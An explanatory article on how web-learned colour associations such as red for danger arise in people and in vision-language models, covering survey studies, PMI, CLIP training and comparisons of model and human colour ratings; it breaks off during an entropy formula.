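# How web-learned associations such as red for danger shape multimodal models' choices under ambiguous instructions

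## What do people associate with red and blue, and what makes an instruction ambiguous?

A colour association is a link between a colour and an idea or feeling, such as red with danger, green with safety or blue with calm. The idea need not have a visible colour of its own. People use these links in signs, pictures and writing, so they are common on the web. Multimodal models, which are AI models that handle more than one kind of data (here images and text), pick up these associations from web material. This often helps them interpret images, such as pictures of red warning signs. The concern is that colour may also affect the result when it has nothing to do with the task.

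A vision-language model (VLM) is a multimodal model that takes images and text and answers in text. For example, a VLM might receive a picture of two buttons, one red and one blue but alike in size and shape, with the instruction "press one". It might answer "blue", and another program would then click the blue button. If it keeps answering "blue", is that because red stands for danger?

### What "press one" leaves open

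The instruction "Press one" is underspecified because several actions would satisfy it, such as pressing the red button or pressing the blue one. People often call such an instruction "ambiguous", though strictly this one has a single, clear meaning.

The wording of an ambiguous instruction doesn't determine whether the choice matters. Suppose both buttons ring the same bell. They are then equivalent options, meaning that neither the instruction nor the consequences give a reason to choose one over the other, so neither choice can be a mistake. A model that pressed blue every time would be doing the job correctly. Its tendency to choose blue would show only over many trials, compared with the even split expected from a fair coin.

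Now suppose that the red button stops a conveyor belt and the blue one starts it. The instruction still permits either, but the person who gave it presumably cares whether the belt runs, so the options are no longer equally good. A sensible assistant would look for a hint of what the person wants, or ask.

When a model cannot tell what the buttons do, colour can be useful evidence, because designers often keep red for stop and emergency controls, and official safety codes use it in a similar way. A model that avoids the red button may be making a reasonable guess about what it does. This differs from habitually choosing blue when the options are two identical bells, even if the log of clicks looks the same.

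If a model tended to choose blue over red when the buttons were for two identical bells, that preference would still need explaining. The association of red with danger predicts it, while the association of red with love predicts the opposite, if it predicts anything. Salience, which is how strongly something stands out visually, might also favour red, whatever the colour means. Or the model may favour whichever button is on the left. So it helps to know what people associate with red and blue, and how firmly they hold those associations, before treating a preference for one button as a sign of a particular meaning.

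### What people connect with each colour

Psychologists mostly study colour associations by asking people about them. In *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations*, Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues (2020) asked 4,598 people from 30 nations, in 22 languages, which emotions they associated with different colours. Each person saw twelve colour words one at a time, without colour patches, above a wheel of twenty emotions. For each word, they selected every emotion they associated with it, or none, and rated the intensity of each one. They chose about three emotions per colour on average. The researchers then estimated the probability that a person would choose each of the 240 colour-emotion pairs, and averaged the results across nations with equal weight.

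The proportion of participants who associated the word "red" with love was 0.66, and with anger 0.48. Pleasure followed at 0.32, then joy and hate at 0.27 each. Because the top two proportions add up to more than one, at least about one person in seven must have chosen both love and anger. Responses for blue were more evenly spread, with contentment and relief at 0.33, interest at 0.25, and sadness at 0.24. No emotion reached 0.4 for blue, the researchers' threshold for a "prominent" association.

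The wider literature also links each colour with both positive and negative feelings. Jonauskaite and Mohr (2025), in *Do we feel colours?*, reviewed 132 peer-reviewed articles published between 1895 and 2022, with 42,266 participants from 64 countries. Of the 54 articles that compared red with named feelings, 38 reported anger or a near synonym, 15 happiness or joy, 14 love or affection, and 5 fear. Of the 40 on blue, 21 reported sadness, 19 calm or relaxation, and 5 feeling secure or safe.

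These article counts do not measure how strongly people hold a link. A study that leaves "love" off its list of answers cannot find a link between red and love. This may partly explain why anger leads for red in the review while love leads in the 30-nation survey, which offered everyone the same twenty emotions. *What Color Is Your Anger?*, a study of English speakers, raises a related doubt: red and anger are the strongest pair in the earlier research, but none of those studies shows that red is specific to anger. People also connect red with love and embarrassment, especially when researchers offer a narrow range of emotions.

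The findings are clearer when researchers ask about broad dimensions of feeling. Jonauskaite and Mohr found almost as many articles that linked red to positive feelings as to negative ones, while blue was positive more often than negative. Red was also linked to high arousal, meaning excitement rather than calm, and to high power, while blue was low on both. The safest summary is that people associate red with excitement and blue with calm. This doesn't show that they see red as bad, and it doesn't determine which of two bells to ring when an instruction is ambiguous.

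Danger was not among the twenty emotions in the 30-nation study. Neither was calm, for which contentment and relief are the closest matches. The nearest emotion to danger is fear, which people associated with red with a probability of only 0.15, against 0.46 for black. Nigerians were an exception, and did connect red with fear as well as with love and anger. But danger is a property of situations, and someone can know that a red light means "watch out" without thinking of red as a fearful colour. A survey of emotions is therefore weak evidence about the link between red and danger that people usually invoke for the red button, and these results don't refute it.

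Reaction times offer a more direct test. In a Stroop-type task, people see words in different ink colours and sort them by meaning, ignoring the ink. They tend to sort faster and make fewer errors when the colour fits the meaning, and researchers use the size of that difference to measure the association without asking people to report it. *Is Red the Colour of Danger?* (Pravossoudovitch, Cury, Young and Elliot, 2014) tested for an implicit association of this kind between red and danger. Jonauskaite and colleagues cite it as evidence of a strong association between red and danger or failure in countries like the United States.

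Related experiments have tested dominance and aggression, which are closer to threat than love is. In *Emotionality of Colors*, Mentzel, Schücker and colleagues (2017) had 30 people sort words in red, blue or grey ink by whether they related to dominance or rest. People sorted the dominance words faster and more accurately in red than in blue. *Exploring the Implicit Link Between Red and Aggressiveness* (Geng, Hong and Zhou, 2021) found that students in Wuhan responded faster when red was paired with aggressiveness and blue with agreeableness than when the pairings were reversed. Because both colours changed at once, this comparison alone can't separate the effect of red from that of blue. Still, these tests suggest that people link red with threat quickly and without deliberation. They provide little evidence of how that link compares with red's other associations, because the experimenters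 offered only two categories.

Most of the survey numbers come from colour words, but a VLM also receives pixels. In *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?* (Jonauskaite, Parraga and colleagues, 2020), 78 people rated colour terms and 54 others rated patches of colour on the same twenty emotions. The two patterns correlated at 0.82, with purple as the clear exception. For red and blue, then, ratings of the words are a decent guide to the emotions people associate with the colours themselves.

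### How far nations agree

Nations appear to agree a good deal. Jonauskaite and colleagues correlated each nation's 240 probabilities with the average of the other 29 and found a mean correlation of 0.88, with a range from 0.68 for Egypt to 0.94 for Spain. Correlations between pairs of nations averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.50 for the Netherlands and Azerbaijan to 0.95 for Switzerland and France.

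A correlation over 240 pairs can hide a lot, though. Many pairs are low nearly everywhere (hardly anyone connects pink with hate), and agreement about what does *not* go together pushes the figure up. The individual probabilities from the same survey, for seven of the nations, vary more than the correlations suggest:

| | Red: love | Red: anger | Red: joy | Blue: contentment | Blue: relief | Blue: sadness |
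|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 nations | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Azerbaijan | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Belgium | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| China | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Colombia | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Egypt | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Estonia | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
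| Finland | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Chinese participants connected red with joy more often than with anger, and Azerbaijanis rarely connected it with anger. Finns connected blue with sadness slightly more often than with contentment, while neighbouring Estonians picked contentment more than twice as often as sadness. Some of the variation between countries comes from how many emotions people picked overall. Across all colours, Azerbaijanis and Egyptians picked significantly fewer than average, and Finns significantly more. But this cannot explain why people in one country picked one emotion more often than another for the same colour. Azerbaijanis picked joy for red three times as often as anger, which differs from the Belgian pattern.

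The researchers tested the same point by training a classifier to guess a person's nation from their 240 answers. It was right for 34.4% of people, compared with 9.7% for always guessing the largest national group. It recognised Nigerians 81% of the time and Spaniards only 7%, which fits the finding that Spain was closest to the global average. Nations gave more similar answers if their languages were related and, to a lesser extent, if they were close together. Language and distance together explained about 15% of the variation in similarity.

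Researchers recruited participants through universities, e-mail and social media, and people mostly filled in the survey online. Only 1,114 of the 4,598 participants were men, though men and women gave almost identical patterns. Relying on people who are online is less of a drawback than usual when studying models that learn from the web, since those people write it. But it leaves claims about all of humanity untested, and Jonauskaite and colleagues say that testing them would take data from small-scale societies.

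### From holding an association to acting on it

Someone who ticks "anger" for red has reported a link between two concepts. That doesn't show that a red wall makes the person angry, as Jonauskaite and colleagues acknowledge about their own survey, and it is even weaker evidence that the person will avoid a red button. Jonauskaite and Mohr found that few researchers had tested whether people feel the emotions they associate with colours, and that those who did had reached no clear answer. Popular writing is much more confident. *Effects of environmental colours in virtual reality* quotes web articles claiming that red raises blood pressure and heart rate and blue lowers them, but describes the scientific evidence for such effects as far scarcer and less straightforward.

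The best-known claim about red's effect on behaviour is that glimpsing it before or during a test makes people do worse. Elliot, Maier, Moller, Friedman and Meinhardt reported this in 2007. In one experiment they wrote a small participant number in the corner of each page in red, green or black ink. In another they briefly showed a coloured rectangle on the cover page. They proposed that people associate red with caution and danger, so seeing it in a test makes them think of failure. People then focus more on avoiding failure, which in this account harms their performance.

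The reported effects were large. Gnambs (2020), in *Limited evidence for the effect of red color on cognitive performance*, lists them for the reasoning tests at between −0.51 and −1.14 in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. Effects of this size from coloured ink should have aroused more suspicion, particularly as each experiment had between 30 and 57 participants. Yet the result looked solid for some years. *No psychological effect of color context in a low level vision task* opens by calling such effects remarkably robust and mentions a related finding by Mehta and Zhu that blue helps with creative tasks and red with detailed ones. It then reports no effect in a simple visual task.

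In later, larger replications, Larsson and von Stumm tested 187 British adults on verbal reasoning, and Steele and colleagues tested 421 people on anagrams. Both found a difference of −0.04. Gnambs pooled 67 effects from 38 independent samples and found a small difference of −0.13, just statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.03). For reasoning tests alone, the difference was still −0.34. But when he added the studies year by year, the effect on reasoning shrank steadily from −0.86, and small studies that found no effect seemed to be missing, as happens when researchers don't publish null results. He applied several statistical corrections for this publication bias, and each brought the estimate for all tests combined to within 0.04 of zero.

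The association between red and danger held up, but the claim that it changes performance did not. Similarly, a model might describe red as the colour of danger whenever someone asks and still press the red button half the time, so evidence that a model has the association is not evidence that the association affects its choices.

Despite the null result on tests, there is limited evidence that red affects people's choices under risk, which are closer to the button example. Gnambs, Appel and Oeberst (2015), in *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*, ran two web experiments. In one, 383 people faced dilemmas between a riskier and a safer course on a page with a university logo in red or grey. Those who saw the red logo leaned towards the safer course, but only when both courses were at least moderately risky. In the other, 144 people played a web game and behaved more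 cautiously when its main objects were red than when they were blue.

The condition in the first experiment is weak evidence that colour counts most when the decision is already hard. The finding rests on one sample, from the years when effects of red on test scores also looked secure, and Gnambs warned in his later meta-analysis against applying its conclusions to risk-taking in either direction. The set-up also differs from the buttons in an important way. The logo was part of the background and the two courses of action carried different risks, so nobody had to choose between a red option and a blue one that were otherwise the same.

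Colour can also affect action by drawing attention, even when it carries no meaning. In *The color red attracts attention in an emotional context*, people responded to a target in 392 milliseconds on average after a red cue, and in 402 milliseconds when the cue was incongruent or absent. The difference is small, and the comparison does not show that responses would have been slower after a blue cue. It does show why choosing a red button is not in itself evidence that a person or model likes red.

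Context also determines which meaning people attach to a colour. Jonauskaite and Mohr restricted their review to colours without a setting, and they regard the associations they found as a pool of available meanings that a situation narrows down. They cite an experiment in which people liked red less after seeing unpleasant red things such as blood, and more after seeing pleasant ones such as berries. On this view, a red button on a drawing of a reactor panel and a red button on a drawing of a valentine card are different stimuli, even if their colour values match exactly. Two plain buttons on a white background provide little context for choosing among red's meanings, which makes them a clean but unusual test.

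### Where the associations come from

Jonauskaite and colleagues set out two explanations for why people associate colours with feelings. The first is repeated experience, some of it with evolutionary significance, such as seeing an angry face redden or an injury bleed. If this were the only cause, people everywhere should have much the same associations. The second is that language, religion, folklore and custom attach feelings to colours more or less arbitrarily, in which case associations should differ between cultures.

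The survey results suggest that colour associations come from both shared experience and culture. Nations broadly agree, which fits shared experience, but those with related languages agree more, which fits culture. Some associations also match local customs. Chinese participants connected white with sadness as well as relief, and people in China commonly wear white at funerals. Greeks connected purple with sadness, and they sometimes wear dark purple in mourning. Experience and culture may both shape associations with red. Blood could link it to danger and sexuality, while a Chinese tradition of red as good fortune strengthens the positive associations and an American habit of using red as a warning strengthens the negative ones. This explanation of red is more a plausible story than a tested result. Physical surroundings seem to contribute too, since a study of 55 countries by the same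 research group found that exposure to sunshine affected how much people associated yellow with joy.

The two explanations are compatible because a single process could underlie both. Jonauskaite and colleagues take this process from research on links between the senses, where two unrelated things become associated when they regularly occur together, either in what a person perceives or in what they hear and read. A person need not have felt fear at the sight of blood to form such an association with red, and may not even need to have seen the colour. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* tests this with people who have never seen red and green as others do but have grown up with the same language and customs. If their associations match everyone else's, conceptual knowledge is enough. Jonauskaite and Mohr count it among the studies that found such a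 match, along with one by Saysani and colleagues in which people blind from birth gave colours much the same emotional meanings as sighted people did.

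## How does a model learn colour associations from web images and text?

People blind from birth can learn from language what others associate with red, so a model could plausibly do the same from text. A multimodal model also trains on captioned images, which often pair a colour in the picture with an idea in the caption. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, which may strengthen or weaken these associations. None of these stages requires anyone to write a rule that red means danger.

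### Words that occur together

If writers often put "red" near "danger", a program can find the link just by counting neighbouring words. In *Colourful Language*, Mohammad (2013) found out which colours people associate with which words, then measured how well this method identifies those associations.

He paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge each word's meaning and colour. They chose the closest in meaning from four other words, which steered them to the intended sense and exposed careless answers. They also chose which of eleven colours they associated with the word, with no option for "none". He sought five answers per word and kept the colour with the most votes, which gave him a lexicon of 8,813 entries. For 32% of the words, at least three people agreed on the colour, compared with roughly 7% if everyone had picked at random. Abstract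 ideas such as danger had strong colour associations almost as often as things people can easily picture.

Mohammad then matched the lexicon with an earlier list of words and emotions. People linked 32% of anger words to red and 31% to black. They linked 32% of fear words to black and 25% to red, but only 7% of joy words to red. They linked red to 22% of negative words and 8% of positive ones, and blue to 4% of negative words and 12% of positive ones.

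Red looks much more negative here than in the 30-nation survey, where love was its leading emotion. This is probably partly because the survey started from colours and asked for feelings, whereas Mohammad started from words and asked for colours, and "love" is only one positive word among many. A model judging a red button starts from the colour, as the survey did, while an image generator told to draw danger starts from the word.

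Mohammad then tested whether word counts in text could predict the colours people chose. He took 177 thesaurus categories in which at least half of the words shared a colour, and found the colour term that appeared most often within a few words of each category's members. This term matched people's choice for 31.4% of categories in the British National Corpus (100 million words of mixed text), 37.9% in a trillion-word sample of the web and 38.3% in Google Books. Random guessing would match 9.1% and always answering "white" would match 33.3%, so counting was only slightly better than a constant answer in the web sample and Google Books, and worse in the British corpus.

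The match in Google Books rose to 60.1% when he allowed only black, red, brown and grey for negative categories, and only colours such as white, green and blue for positive ones. However, he had used people's answers to sort the colours into positive and negative, so the improvement doesn't come from text alone.

Neighbouring words are a crude measure because a language model can also learn indirect links. It can connect "red" with "danger" because both occur near "warning", even if they rarely share a sentence. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, looked for such links in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Their method, projection, can measure whether the list for "red" lies nearer to the "hot" or "cold" end of a line between the two. The results predicted ratings from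 blind and sighted people, though how well depended on the training text. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, likewise conclude that the statistical structure of language contains these associations. Text also holds some information about how colours look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) reports that the relations between colour terms in text-only models correspond to the perceived similarity of the colours, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

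### Allowing for chance

Black and white turn up near almost everything because they are common words, which makes raw counts misleading. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the proportion of cases that contain both, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the proportions that contain each. PMI is zero if the two are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. PMI is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio of how often the two occur together to how often chance predicts they would.

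As an invented example, take 1,000,000 captioned images:

| | Caption mentions danger | Caption doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image mainly red | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |
| Image not mainly red | 700 | 899,300 | 900,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

A tenth of the images are red. If colour and danger were unrelated, about 100 of the 1,000 danger captions would belong to red images. The table shows 300, so the pair is three times as common as chance would predict, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

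A strong association between red and danger can still be weak evidence about any one red object. In this example, 30% of the danger images are red, but only 0.3% of the red images have a danger caption, compared with 0.1% of all images. Red can also be strongly associated with several concepts at once. Suppose that 5,000 captions mentioned love and 1,500 of their images were red. Love would then have the same PMI with red as danger does, and five times as many red images, so these counts would give no reason to interpret a plain red button as a threat.

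### What pictures add to captions

The example uses counts of the colours in images because people often leave the obvious out of captions. Someone who posts a photo of a stop sign has little reason to mention that it is red. In *Is BERT Blind?*, Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023) counted colour words in the captions of LAION, a large collection of image-caption pairs from the web. The most common colour word directly before "banana" was "green", and before "swan" it was "black".

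In their main experiment, Alper and colleagues compared language models trained only on text with the text-processing halves of models trained on images and captions. The larger version of BERT, a text-only model from 2018, gave the usual colour for 49% of 52 objects, while OpenCLIP, trained on LAION, did so for 94%. Both figures are for the most favourable wording of the question, and the two kinds of model had to be questioned in different ways, so the comparison is a little uneven. A more informative comparison is with the colour word that most often preceded each object's name in LAION's captions, which gave a score of 55%. OpenCLIP's much higher score suggests that it learned something from the images beyond what the colour words could provide, although the captions may also have helped in ways that this simple count doesn't capture.

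These models are now old, and the test covered only objects. Nobody can photograph danger itself, so a model has to connect it with red through things like warning signs, blood and fire. The colours in images do seem to carry some of this abstract meaning. *comp-syn* (2020) represents more than 40,000 English words by the colours of images found for them, and these representations distinguished metaphorical word pairs from literal ones about as well as word2vec, a standard text-based embedding.

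### Contrastive training

The best-known way to learn from captioned images is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) that the rest of the model can use, and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Each round of training goes as follows:

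1. Take a batch of *N* images with their captions. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs.
2. Turn every image and every caption into a vector, and scale all the vectors to length one.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. For vectors of length one, this means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.
4. Adjust both encoders so that the *N* true pairs become more similar and the *N*² − *N* mismatched pairs less so.

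A single number, the loss, measures how badly the model does at this matching, and training lowers it:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(y_k)/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f(x_k)\cdot g(y_i)/\tau}}\right]$$

In this formula, *f*(*x*) is the vector for an image, *g*(*y*) is the vector for a caption, and τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Each fraction is the probability the model assigns to a correct match. The left fraction is for selecting a caption for an image, and the right is for selecting an image for a caption.

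In an invented example, a photo of a red warning sign has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, "danger, high voltage", and 0.20 with the only other caption in the batch, "a calm lake". At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the model gives the right caption a probability of 0.81. Training raises the photo's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other, and the adjustment is stronger the further that probability is from 1.

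The encoder computes every image's vector with the same weights, so a change that moves this sign towards "danger" tends to move other images that share its features, including its redness. In another batch, a photo of a red rose may appear alongside the caption about high voltage, and training then pushes red and danger apart. After many batches, the strength of the association depends on how often red and danger occur together compared with chance.

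Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) state this as a mathematical result in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*. In the limit of very large batches, the loss is lowest when the similarity between an image and a caption, divided by τ, equals their PMI plus a constant. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a related result for the dataset as a whole. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between image vectors and caption vectors, which is the average PMI of the true pairs.

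Suppose that redness and danger were all that mattered in the invented table. Leaving out the constant, a red image should score ln 3, or about 1.10, with a danger caption, while an image of another colour should score about −0.25. Radford and colleagues allowed the temperature to multiply similarities by up to 100. At that setting, a difference of only 0.0135 in cosine similarity produces the gap of 1.35 between the two scores, so an association can affect the model's matching even when the cosine similarities differ very little.

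Real models only approximate this ideal. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may not find the best solution, and that similarities between single vectors may be too simple to represent every relation between images and captions. The result also concerns the kinds of images that appear in the training data. A plain red square on a white page is unusual in that data, so its similarity to "danger" depends on how the encoder generalises from signs, roses and sports cars. Researchers have to measure that similarity directly. *Hues and Cues* (2025) does this by comparing CLIP's matches between 480 flat colours and 34 words with six people's choices.

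CLIP also recognises some colours better than others. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that in tests it favoured labels for colours with a hue, such as red or blue, over black, white and grey. When a grey, black or white object stood on a coloured background, CLIP tended to label the object with the background's colour. A strong red could therefore affect how the model describes a nearby object, regardless of what red is associated with.

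### From the image encoder to the language model

CLIP can match a picture with a caption but can't write an answer, so developers often build a VLM by joining CLIP's image encoder to a language model. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) describes CLIP as still widely used this way. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) explains the usual arrangement. The image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then uses them and the user's question to write its answer. Developers train the connector and the language model on questions and answers about pictures, and usually leave the image encoder unchanged.

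A VLM's link between red and danger could come from its image encoder or its language model. The encoder's vectors for a red panel may resemble those for threatening scenes. Or the encoder may pass on little more than the colour, and the language model may add the association with danger that it learned from text. If a VLM calls the panel dangerous, we can't tell from that answer alone which of these happened.

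Qu and Xie found signs that patterns in the encoder's training data affect the final answer. They calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs, and generated 200,000 test images, each showing an object to recognise alongside something that the captions paired with it often, rarely or never. A CLIP model trained on those captions was 14 percentage points more accurate for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between accuracy and PMI was 0.97.

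They then built a version of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on a CLIP encoder trained on the same data. Its accuracy on two standard sets of questions about pictures also rose with the PMI of the words in the question and answer. The correlations were 0.70 and 0.62, with a 15-point accuracy gap between the extremes on both sets. LLaVA-1.5 is small and old by current standards, but larger encoders reduced the gap only slightly, which gives some reason to expect the effect in bigger models too.

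Qu and Xie also found that when the correct answer to a question was "yes", LLaVA gave it more often if the words in the question had high PMI (a correlation of 0.77). They interpret this as a bias towards "yes", regardless of the picture. But a model that was better at recognising familiar combinations would produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence of bias would be "yes" answers to questions whose correct answer is "no".

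### Training on people's preferences

After training a model on web data, many developers have people compare answers and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If those people associate red with danger, they may favour an answer that calls a red panel threatening, which would strengthen the model's association. They may instead favour answers that describe only what the picture shows, or that ask what a button does, which would weaken it. Both possibilities are guesses, because the closest evidence comes from other kinds of later training and doesn't involve colour.

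LLaVA's training on questions and answers did not remove the patterns that Qu and Xie traced to the encoder's data. They also tried to remove such a pattern from CLIP by pasting small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs and training CLIP further on the results. The accuracy gap between commonly and rarely paired objects fell from 10 points to 1 on new photographs edited in the same way, but the extra training barely changed the pattern on the generated images from their first experiment.

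If colour associations behave similarly, training could remove an association in the situations the training covers but leave it intact elsewhere. A model trained not to call red things dangerous in conversation might still avoid a red button when it controls a mouse.

### Do the data cause the association?

The direct way to show that training data causes an association is to change the data and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. Qu and Xie changed the test pictures instead. Pasting a second object into a photograph changed how well CLIP recognised the main one, with worse results when the two rarely appeared together in the captions. This shows that the pasted object affects CLIP's answer. The role of the training captions is still an inference, but a reasonable one, since pointwise mutual information (PMI) already allows for how common each word is.

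Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, come closer to isolating the data. They examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, and tested which groups of things each model placed nearer to pleasant than to unpleasant words or images. For flowers and insects, the test works out how much more similar each item is to the pleasant set than to the unpleasant one:

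$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in\text{pleasant}}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in\text{unpleasant}}\cos(w,b)$$

It then subtracts the average for insects from the average for flowers, and divides by the standard deviation over all the items. The result exceeded 1 both for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons, whether the researchers used words, images or a mixture. Across all the tests, including those of gender, race and age, 79% of the 3,406 results had the direction expected from people.

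Ghate and colleagues used a regression to separate the influence of the dataset from that of the model's design and size, and found that the dataset was the strongest predictor. Models trained on most of the other kinds of dataset had effects 0.31 to 0.61 larger than those of models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced people's names with the word "person". Model design, number of parameters and amount of data were not statistically significant predictors.

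The study by Ghate and colleagues is good evidence that the choice of data matters, but it compares existing models rather than retraining one. The datasets differ in many ways, so the regression can't identify which images or captions were responsible. The study also measured associations with pleasantness and did not test colours. Researchers could adapt the test by replacing flowers and insects with red and blue patches, and pleasant and unpleasant words with words for safety and danger.

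The largest effects came from datasets that a neural network had filtered for quality. LAION-400M was built with a similar filter, which used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text were too dissimilar. If CLIP already rated red images as slightly closer to "danger", the filter would keep slightly more red danger signs for the next model to train on. This feedback is plausible, but it is also an inference.

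For text, van Paridon and colleagues did change the training data, removing various sources of colour information before training word embeddings on it. This kind of experiment can show which passages an association comes from, at least in embeddings, which are much simpler than vision-language models.

Models may be able to learn colour associations without captions. In an early study, *Investigating Emotion-Color Association in Deep Neural Networks*, Gupta and Gupta (2020) tested networks trained only to name objects in photographs. They asked 56 people to choose one of five colours for each of 50 emotional pictures in greyscale, and compared the choices with how similar the networks' vectors for each picture were to their vectors for the plain colours. For the best network the correlation was 0.33, and it fell to about 0.1 or less when they shuffled the colour labels. This is weak evidence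 that the networks learned a link between colour and emotion, because frightening pictures may be darker and so more similar to a black patch. The correlation rose to 0.63 only after they fitted the vectors to people's answers.

The more recent paper *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports that ratings from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, correlate strongly with people's, and concludes that web-scale data contain the associations. It also leaves it to future experiments to test whether changing how often colours and concepts occur together changes what people learn. To run the same experiment on a model, researchers would first need a real count of red danger images in place of the invented 300. They would then recolour some of those images, train a second model on the altered set and check whether it associated red less strongly with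 danger.

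## How closely do models' colour associations match people's?

A VLM can apply an association with red only if it recognises red. A model that often mistakes red for orange might answer differently from people even if it has learned the same associations.

### Recognising and naming colours

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on multiple-choice questions about colour and compared most of the results with people's. People correctly answered 92.0% of the questions that asked what colour an object was or whether a certain colour appeared in the picture. With step-by-step reasoning, the best model, Google's Gemini 2 Flash, scored 82.9% on these questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 77.6%.

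The gap between models and people depended on the task. The best model was almost as accurate as people at picking out objects of a stated colour (89.6% against 90.1%). People scored 94.0% at reading numbers or words hidden in coloured dots, as in a test for colour blindness, but no model scored above 66.8%. Newer models have replaced all of these and would probably score higher.

In the closest test, *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed plain coloured images to six open VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the 111 strong, typical colours on which people agree most, the VLMs gave the usual name between 83% and 100% of the time. Over a full set of 330 colours, including pale and in-between ones, they matched two computational models of human colour naming only 64% to 83% of the time. A VLM of this kind will therefore usually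 recognise a bright red or blue, but is less reliable with a dusty pink. Two plain buttons should be among the easier cases.

The models also differed in how finely they divided the colours. GLM-4.1V used "blue" for many different shades, while Qwen2.5 distinguished light blue from dark blue. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the names changed when they enlarged the language model but kept the same image encoder, and that a model could name the same colour differently on different objects. So a VLM's colour word depends on its language model and the rest of the picture as well as the colour.

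Leaving colour names aside, some models arrange colours by similarity much as people do. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP came closest to people's judgements of how similar colours look. Models' colour perception is imperfect, but it is good enough for strong reds and blues that differences between their associations and people's are worth studying separately.

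### Rating colours against concepts

The most detailed comparison so far is in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, by Mukherjee, Mohapatra, Rogers and Schloss. They used ratings from 720 American undergraduates, who had each used a slider to rate how strongly they associated each of 71 colour patches with each of five concepts. The ratings covered 70 concepts in total, from "carrot" to "justice".

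The researchers then gave GPT-4 a concept and a hex code, which is the six-character code that specifies a colour on a web page, and asked for a rating between 0 and 1. They also tested GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, and three smaller open models. For each concept they correlated the model's 71 ratings with the students' average ratings, and then took the mean over all the concepts:

| Model | How it received the colour | Mean correlation with people |
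|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hex code | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | Hex code, with all 71 codes listed first | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | Hex code, average of ten ratings | 0.73 |
| GPT-4V | Patch | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V | Patch and hex code | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3 (text only) | Hex code | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3-VL | Patch and hex code | 0.50 |
| OpenCLIP | Patch | 0.37 |
| Half of the students against the other half | Patch | 0.93 |

A correlation measures whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. GPT-4 could rate every colour twice as high as people did and still have a correlation of 1. These correlations therefore show that GPT-4 mostly agreed with the students about which colours suit a concept better than others, but they give little information about whether its associations were as strong.

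The last row gives the highest score a model could reasonably reach, and every model scored below it. This standard is demanding because it compares one group's average with another's. A single student's ratings would probably match the group average less closely, so GPT-4V could score well below 0.93 and still be about as typical as many individual students.

Agreement varied enormously between concepts. With a single hex code, GPT-4's correlation with people ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. "Love" was among the concepts on which it matched people well, and "greed" was among those on which it didn't. Mukherjee and colleagues explain most of this by how specific a concept's colours are. They measured that with entropy:

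$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{71}p_i\ln p_i$$

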